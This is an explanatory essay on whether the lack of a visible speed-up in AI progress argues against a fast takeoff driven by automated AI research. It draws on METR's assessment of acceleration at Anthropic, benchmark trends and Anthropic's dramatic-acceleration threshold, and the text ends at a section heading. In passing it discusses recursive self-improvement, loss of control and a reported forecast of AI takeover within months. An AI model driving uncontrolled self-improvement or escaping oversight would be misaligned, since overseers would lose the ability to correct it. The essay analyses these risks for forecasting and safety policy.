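# Does the Absence of a Visible Speed-up Count Against a Fast Takeoff from Automated AI Research?

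## What is the argument from missing acceleration, and what does it assume?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that help with research to AI systems far beyond human ability. Forecasters call a takeoff fast if it takes months or a year or two, and slow if it takes many years. The main reason to expect a fast one is that AI systems might come to do all the work of AI research. Each generation could then build a better successor, perhaps in less time than the last generation needed. Those who make the argument from missing acceleration object that AI systems already do some of this work, so AI progress should already be speeding up if this expectation were right. They see no such speed-up and conclude that a fast takeoff is not near, or not coming.

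### The work that AI might take over

AI research has roughly four parts. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a new network design, a better source of training data or another way of rewarding good answers. They and their engineers write code to implement them. They then run experiments, usually by training small models with and without the change and comparing the results. The ideas that work go into a training run, in which the company uses a very large number of chips for weeks or months to produce the model it will release. Having ideas and writing code mostly take people's time, while experiments and training runs also take computation, and writing code faster does not speed up the chips.

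Automation of AI research means AI systems doing work that human researchers and engineers would otherwise do. It is partial while humans still do some of the work and full when they no longer need to do any. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote that AI systems already helped with tasks such as writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data. For full automation, they described systems that handle the whole cycle on their own, from formulating research questions and designing experiments to testing and refining the new model.

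### Level and growth rate

A new AI model can be far more capable than last year's even if progress has not sped up, and the argument depends on this distinction. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Two possible futures both start with a one-hour horizon. In one, the horizon doubles every four months indefinitely. In the other, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

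| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | start | start |
| 2 hours | month 4 | month 4 |
| 8 hours | month 12 | month 10.8 |
| 64 hours | month 24 | month 18.7 |
| 512 hours | month 36 | month 24.5 |
| 4,096 hours | month 48 | month 28.7 |
| about 1 million hours | month 80 | month 35.1 |

The middle column shows exponential growth at a constant rate. The horizon grows eightfold every year and reaches 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work, after four years. Exponential growth alone does not make an explosion. A post from Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP) illustrates this with a savings account. Money at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, but its owner never becomes suddenly and unimaginably rich.

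In the right-hand column the growth rate rises. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on. This endless series adds up to 40 months, so in theory the horizon passes every finite length before month 40. The philosopher Toby Ord examines such curves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls growth towards a vertical asymptote singular, and he finds it harder to achieve than recent economics-style models would suggest. He also points to a neglected class of curves that grow faster than any exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote. If the first doubling took 4 months and the next ones took a half, a third and a quarter of that, the growth rate would keep rising, but the total time would have no limit. Singular growth requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. This is Ord's term for the time it takes to go once round the loop from better AI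 to better research and back.

A more modest kind of acceleration is also easy to confuse with a runaway. The doubling time might drop from eight months to four and then stay there, which looks like a straight line with one bend on a logarithmic chart. AI help with research could cause such a bend, since a fixed amount of help speeds up progress by a fixed factor. To produce the curve in the right-hand column, the help has to keep growing as the models improve, and quickly enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement.

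### Four premises that cannot all be true

The argument is easiest to examine as four statements.

1. Full automation of AI research would make AI progress explode.
2. The effect grows smoothly with the share of the research that AI does.
3. AI already does a substantial share.
4. AI progress shows no matching speed-up.

The four statements contradict one another. If full automation would have an explosive effect, and that effect comes on smoothly as more research is automated, then automating a substantial share should already produce a visible speed-up. The sceptic concludes that full automation would not be explosive. Anyone who thinks it would be has to reject one of the other three statements, or explain why the speed-up exists but isn't visible.

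The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that Good had skipped over the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further ability a system gains by applying its ability to improving itself.

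Suppose researchers make AI software twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort doubles, but the next doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last because the easy discoveries have already been made. Modellers write r for the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. At r = 1 the extra workers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and the doubling time stays constant. At r = 2 each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before, and at r = 0.5 each takes twice as long. (This ignores the chips that experiments need.) A software intelligence explosion, a dramatic and self-feeding speed-up with the stock of chips held fixed, therefore requires r above 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds wider loops in which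 AI also improves chip technology and then chip production. From evidence on diminishing returns, the paper estimates that the software loop is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation, and that the loop through all three very likely would eventually. So a sceptic who dismissed the software loop would still have to address the slower loops through hardware.

Good's argument is about a machine that is already better than every human at everything. He made no claim about weaker machines, so his argument doesn't imply that a company in which AI does a third of the research should see a third of the speed-up, or any. Expecting a partial speed-up from partial automation requires a claim about continuity, and the best-known source for one is "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI,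 someone will build a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make. The slightly worse AI would already have changed the world a good deal, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that was changing fast.

Christiano's essay is an odd source for a sceptical argument. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and even the four-year doubling would be several times faster than any growth the world economy has known. The assumption of continuity that makes a missing speed-up reassuring also makes a visible one alarming. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months.

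The argument depends most on the smoothness premise, because without it the present is no guide to what full automation would do. Critics of the premise compare the feedback loop in AI research to a nuclear chain reaction, which stays faint until it can sustain itself. Even if the premise holds, the speed-up need not be proportional to the share of research that is automated. It could grow without a jump and still come almost entirely in the last few per cent of automation, in which case we could learn little from half-automated research.

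People who claim that AI already does a substantial share of the research usually cite figures from the AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 (HotHardware, *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*). A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and that choosing which problems are worth solving remains a human strength. Code is one of the four parts of the work, so AI could write most of it and still do a much smaller share of the research.

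The last premise, that no matching speed-up has appeared, follows a tradition of testing for explosive growth by looking for early signs. The Yale economist William Nordhaus formalized this approach in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", which circulated from 2015. In his model, computers increasingly replace other inputs until growth runs away. He used the model to work out which signs should appear beforehand, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of national income going to capital. He then checked the data and concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests cover the whole economy, where a change inside a few AI companies would show up late, if at all.

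Benjamin Todd applied the same approach to AI itself in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He looked at benchmark results, AI companies' revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. He thought an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal. He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more doubtful about the public evidence. It argues that benchmarks measure what models can do, but that measuring how much they speed up AI development requires data from inside the companies.

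Such data appeared in November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its central estimate that the company's benchmark scores have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, nobody can now take the missing speed-up for granted. The premises also don't specify how large a rise in the growth rate would be "matching", meaning the rise one should expect from the automation achieved so far. Without that number, one can't tell whether a given rise contradicts the explosion or confirms it.

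### Not imminent, slow, or never

Writers who start from the missing speed-up arrive at conclusions of very different strength.

The mildest conclusion is that an explosion is not imminent. It requires only the smoothness premise, that an explosion has to begin with a ramp, and the observation that there is no ramp. It does not depend on what share of research AI does today. The weak point is that the ramp could be short. In the table above, the two futures reach an eight-hour horizon only about five weeks apart, but two years later the one with shrinking doubling times has reached roughly a million hours. If the curve can bend that quickly, a straight line over a year or so is little evidence against an imminent explosion.

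The claim that takeoff will be slow also depends on how much of the research AI does today. The reasoning is that AI already does much of the work and progress has barely sped up, so the feedback loop is weak and automating the rest will speed progress up only moderately. But if AI's current share is small, even people who believe in an explosion should expect a small effect so far.

Some people think the explosion will never happen. Missing acceleration alone cannot establish this, since a feedback loop that is weak now might strengthen later, and they usually also appeal to diminishing returns. The undated essay *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, on the blog From the New World, puts the probability of near-infinite improvement within weeks at far less than 0.01 per cent, arguing that every research field in history has run into diminishing returns. It notes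 that other fields have also built better tools for themselves, such as microscopes and particle accelerators. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives more examples of feedback loops that did not lead to runaway growth. Better chips run the software that designs chips, and evolution has improved its own mechanisms, including mutation rates, without a biological singularity.

These examples show that a feedback loop is not enough for an explosion, but they give much weaker support for a probability of one in ten thousand. A microscope helps a biologist but does not replace one, so in all the research fields on the list, the number of researchers still grew at the pace of human population and training. Full automation would remove that limit. Diminishing returns might still prevent an explosion, but the history of fields staffed by humans does not settle whether they would.

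### Naam's case

The fullest recent statement of the sceptical position is Ramez Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest post of 27 September 2026 on Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith. Naam, a science-fiction novelist and technology writer, expects very rapid AI progress and thinks that fully autonomous self-improvement will arrive at some point, but he doubts that it would lead to a runaway speed-up.

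Naam distinguishes five types of self-improvement. In Type 1, AI raises the productivity of human researchers. In Types 2 to 4, the AI works with increasing autonomy but still faces diminishing returns. Type 5 is the runaway loop to superintelligence. Naam sees real progress on the first two types, no clear evidence yet for Type 3, and certainly none for Type 4. He does not expect Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

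Under the heading "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration", Naam claims that AI capability has risen steeply but the rate of progress has not kept increasing. He also claims that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. If he is right, a straight trend does not show that AI help is useless, because the help may be offsetting the growing difficulty of research. But the trend would stay straight only as long as the help and the difficulty grew at the same rate.

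Naam also writes that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Loop strength can be defined as the percentage rise in the rate of algorithmic improvement that follows from a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency, with all feedback counted. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given capability takes less computation to reach. Above a strength of 1 the loop accelerates unaided, so Naam's range corresponds to a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. This estimate comes from research in which humans still do much of the work. Applying it to research in which they do none requires the smoothness premise again.

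Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, which published how often its models completed internal research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long a human would need. On tasks of under 15 minutes, the models succeeded unaided 86 per cent of the time. Their 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. Naam compares this with horizons based on benchmarks. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was three hours at the same success rate. For OpenAI's own models, he uses a rule of thumb from the research group Epoch AI, by which five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, correspond to about one doubling of METR's horizon. That gives around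 four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 and 44 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff, had also projected about eleven hours for July 2026. Naam concedes that METR's tasks differ from OpenAI's, but he thinks the gaps are too big for that to explain.

Naam (2026) published newer figures on 21 November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In these, OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so the gap widened. Horizons projected from the Epoch index were now 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's equivalent.

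This is good evidence that research agents are much less reliable at work than on benchmarks, and it supports the conclusion that an explosion is not imminent. But it fits awkwardly with the argument from missing acceleration. If AI systems can reliably do only a quarter of an hour of research on their own, then AI does not yet do a substantial share of research without people, and we can learn little from the lack of a speed-up about what more reliable systems would do. Naam also cites a graph from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the company's research tasks but completes none autonomously. His doubts about a runaway after full automation therefore have to rest on the estimate of loop strength and on diminishing returns. Smith's summary of the post in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists the short task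 lengths, the diminishing returns, the exponentially rising cost and the missing acceleration as four separate arguments, which seems right.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert also rejects a fast takeoff, but he argues from the daily work of building language models and makes little use of trend lines. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he says that recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects AI models to become central to their own development while friction erodes all three conditions. He thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

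Part of the friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but that does not reliably make the model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures at once. Lambert remembers the excitement about AutoML during his doctorate. It promised to automate the search for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

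Some of the gain is also lost when work is done in parallel. Lambert invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture: if a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, no number of extra workers can make the whole job more than ten times faster. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, and some people can still benefit from thirty or forty, but very few could come up with three hundred tasks a day. He expects the models to hit the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Naam raised a related doubt about large swarms of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026).

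The remaining factors are computation and office politics. Agents mostly work on local optimisations that use less than a million dollars of resources a day, and Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of chips for AI systems to run research from end to end. He thinks this slows improvement only slightly, but that it should reassure people who fear a loss of control.

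Lambert's view, unlike the argument from missing acceleration, is compatible with a speed-up. He expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, with AI speeding up engineering and routine research, and he reads such surges as the early part of an S-curve that later levels off: "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is therefore a serious problem for anyone whose case rests on the fourth premise, but much less of a problem for him. However, his view is harder to test, because a year or two of faster progress fits an S-curve as well as it fits the start of an explosion.

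## Has AI progress accelerated?

AI progress has sped up on some measures but not on others. On public measures, it sped up in 2024 and has since been fast and fairly steady. Anthropic's internal scores show another speed-up from October 2025. AI help with research can hardly explain the 2024 speed-up, but it probably explains most of the recent one at Anthropic.

### How the two main measures work

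Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, drew on 37 benchmarks when Todd described it. A simple average would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests, and a test that every new model passes cannot tell them apart. Epoch therefore borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D, the expected score is

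score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Some models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, and they link the two. That is how GPT-4 from 2023 and a model from 2026 can sit on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

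The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 is not "twice as capable" as one at 80, but one can compare how many points the best models gain per year. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a straight line on the ECI chart already represents exponential growth in those odds. Acceleration would make the line steeper.

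METR estimates time horizons from a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 or 80 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on self-contained, checkable tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it could replace an employee for a day and a half.

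### The public trends since 2019

The table compares the two measures. The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

| Model | Date | ECI | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
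| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 (converted) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a working week |

Progress on Epoch's index sped up in April 2024, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025. The best score had risen about 15 points a year since then, about 90 per cent faster than before, so the earlier pace must have been about 8 points a year. Epoch's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since late 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the best score rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the frontier has risen 16.4 points a year since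 August 2025, according to the Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its version than on Epoch's. The difference between 14 and 16.4 might be a speed-up of about a sixth, or it might come from the choice of benchmarks and dates. Either way, it is much smaller than the near-doubling of 2024.

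Time horizons are usually said to have doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January 2026 data gave a doubling time of 196 days (about six and a half months) for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. This shortening could reflect a curve that keeps bending upwards or a single bend around the start of 2024, and later estimates favour a single bend. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 4.2 months. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

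METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is a little slower than January's 89 days and a little faster than the spring estimates. These differences are small enough to come from METR's correction, the new tasks and the choice of success rate. If the doubling time had been shrinking since January, it would now be well under three months.

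The two measures also agree. Naam uses the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points a year, every four months. These are close to the doubling times in METR's data before and after the change, so the two charts probably show the same acceleration.

A short straight stretch of such a chart is easy to over-read. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's new figures for GPT-5 on the forum LessWrong. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. One commenter called the 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve in AI 2027, on which the 80 per cent horizon would reach four hours by the end of that year. He doubted that any model would come close in 2025, and he was right. But Claude Mythos Preview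 reached three to four hours in spring 2026, so reality was only a few months behind the curve that he thought refuted. (METR had changed its task set in between, which alone raised GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon to 3.6 hours, so the comparison is rough.)

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models from 2026 did better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. This is a real speed-up, but in one domain. A hacking attempt clearly succeeds or fails, so developers can train models on many similar attempts. Hacking skill can therefore jump without any change in the speed of AI research as a whole.

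The steady fast trend is in work that is easy to check, and nobody has a comparably long series for work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results of METR's November update, which included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models with the highest scores on the ECI.

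OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses records of the company's own research, which are closer to real work. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on the shorter ones, so the horizon at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's old trend of doubling every seven months, and it may be as fast as the new one. At 80 per cent success, Naam finds much slower growth in OpenAI's data. The records begin only in January 2026, so we can use them to estimate the pace of progress but cannot tell whether it has changed. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have begun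 to give agents different tasks as the models improved.

### Why the bend of 2024 says little about AI doing research

The almost twofold speed-up came too early to support the case for a fast takeoff. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 3, could complete software tasks of about four minutes. By Anthropic's own account, its staff were then using chatbots to write short snippets of code and pasting them into their files by hand. The amount of code each engineer merged per day had stayed flat since 2021 and began to climb only in 2025, after Claude could run code itself. An assistant that is reliable for a few minutes at a time could not have nearly doubled the pace of the whole field.

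A better explanation is that researchers found a new way to train models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Then, in post-training, developers adjust it to be useful, and they have come to rely on reinforcement learning to do this. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Doing this on a large scale produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe large gains in mathematics and science during 2025, which they note came mostly without larger training runs.

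OpenAI has since published data that support this explanation. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies report their models' perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, which isolates the results of pretraining. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 does far better than GPT-5.2. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

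OpenAI released o1 several months after the estimated date of April 2024, but fitting two straight lines to scattered points can easily give a date that is off by that much. Todd also notes the irony that many people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall.

The 2024 speed-up therefore does not support the case for a feedback loop, and it makes later speed-ups harder to interpret. If human researchers with little AI help could nearly double the pace of progress by finding one good method and scaling it up, they could do so again. Anyone who attributes a new speed-up to AI has to rule out another such discovery.

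### Claude Mythos Preview

This problem came up in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos was far better at hacking than earlier models, and people began to ask whether a second acceleration had started.

The answer seemed to depend on the index. When Todd looked, Epoch had not published a score for Mythos, but others had converted Anthropic's results to Epoch's scale and got about 161, close to the existing trend. Todd thought even this was slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Anthropic's own index, AECI, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two. Todd guessed that AECI contained more coding and agentic tasks (those a model carries out over many steps with tools), while Epoch's index gave more weight to mathematics. He preferred to watch Anthropic's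 index because he thought agentic coding mattered more for a feedback loop.

A commenter objected that both charts used the same data, because the "Epoch" figure was only Anthropic's score converted to another scale. If so, the tests cannot explain why the charts disagree, and the reason is probably that they compare Mythos with different models. AECI compares it with earlier Anthropic models, whereas the ECI trend follows the best model from any company. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so Mythos could be a large jump for Anthropic and still be roughly on trend for the field.

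Todd had also said that Mythos's 80 per cent time horizon would help to settle the matter, and from the AECI score he expected it to be about six hours. METR's estimate was lower, three hours in Naam's first account and four in his later one. But Opus 4.6's horizon was only about one hour, and at a doubling time of four months, going from one hour to three takes more than six months. So the horizon is also evidence of a jump ahead of trend, though it comes from one model, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure.

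One of four explanations Todd considered was that the jump was a fluke or catching up. A single model can land above a trend line by luck, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the field until it catches up.

Another cause was an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times the size. A company that increases its training computation that much in one step gets capabilities earlier than it otherwise would. It cannot keep making increases that large, so the trend should return to its old slope.

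A third possibility was that the models were acquiring general agentic skill. A model that can plan and correct its own errors well enough to finish tasks of several weeks might need little more to finish tasks of several months. If so, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even without AI helping with the research. The same commenter had come to doubt this, because a junior developer who can handle a feature that takes several weeks is not necessarily ready to plan a project with a million lines of code.

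The last explanation was the feedback loop, with AI making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast. Todd doubted this. Researchers said that Mythos made them four times as productive, but he preferred an outside estimate of about 1.6 times. Since research also needs computation, he reckoned that this would speed up progress only about 1.2 times. Even if the fourfold figure were right, Anthropic estimated that progress would be less than twice as fast. Todd thought catching up and the large training run were the most plausible explanations but did not rule out the others.

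Later evidence has weakened both of his preferred explanations. A fluke should fade with the next few models, but the acceleration on Anthropic's index did not. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has since trained at least three more models, in runs that ended between July and October, and had not released them by early November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he argues that this reading fails once the internal models are included. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures for training computation, is confident that faster growth in this computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic also cannot keep catching up indefinitely, because its Claude Fable 5.2 is now one of the two top models on the ECI.

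Some of the gain was probably still catch-up. Naam thinks that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came while the company was behind the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, since inputs include more than training compute, but the two analyses differ on how much of the acceleration could be due to AI.

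### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

How much AI contributes matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In practice, Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, a test that covers partial as well as full automation. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR also thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

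The test starts with the AECI scores of Anthropic's models, ordered by date. A line fitted to the older models gives the historical pace, and a line fitted to the recent models gives the current pace. The acceleration is the recent slope divided by the older one. A ratio of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Because the threshold concerns AI's contribution, Anthropic also has to estimate how much of the change came from more staff, more computation or new human ideas, and exclude it. The faster pace must also last, because one unusually large model can steepen a short line for a few months.

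In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

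In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that progress was now "drastically faster" and called on the industry to slow down. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a technical document reporting its tests of the model. In it, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but did not find a sustained doubling of pace that it could attribute to AI. The two statements are compatible, because a company could fairly call a 1.5-times speed-up drastic even though it falls short of the company's threshold of a sustained doubling.

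Anthropic next reported a higher figure, 1.7 times, in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's November estimate was higher still, at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If AI caused 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is therefore consistent with Anthropic's denial that AI has doubled it. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution may have been large for only part of the year.

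The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. At 1.4, the same 80 per cent share would imply a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that the index covers work that is easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025,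 falls almost entirely after the bend in Epoch's index, so Anthropic's new pace is fast even compared with a period when the field was already progressing quickly.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, reading the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, thought that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying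 that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

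## How much has AI sped up AI researchers so far?

METR estimated how much AI has contributed by working backwards from Anthropic's benchmark scores. Another approach is to estimate how much more work researchers get done with AI than without it. This bears on the simplest reply to the argument from missing acceleration, which is that AI was too weak to help much until recently. If that is right, the argument's premise that AI already does a substantial share of the research was false for most of the years in which people looked for a speed-up, and the steady trend of those years is weak evidence about what more capable AI would do.

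The quantity to measure is labour uplift, the ratio of the research labour a person delivers with AI help to what they deliver without it. An uplift of 2 would let 100 researchers do the work of 200, though the pace of progress would less than double.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published soon after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, Ege Erdil said the field was "very far" from having models that could do even fairly simple software engineering on their own, and that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data for automating software engineering. The evidence at the time included RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which METR compared models with human experts over different amounts of time. The models did better for the first two hours and then fell behind. The problems were also self-contained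 and easy to check, and Charles Foster of METR saw a big gap between them and real AI research.

### METR's trial of early 2025

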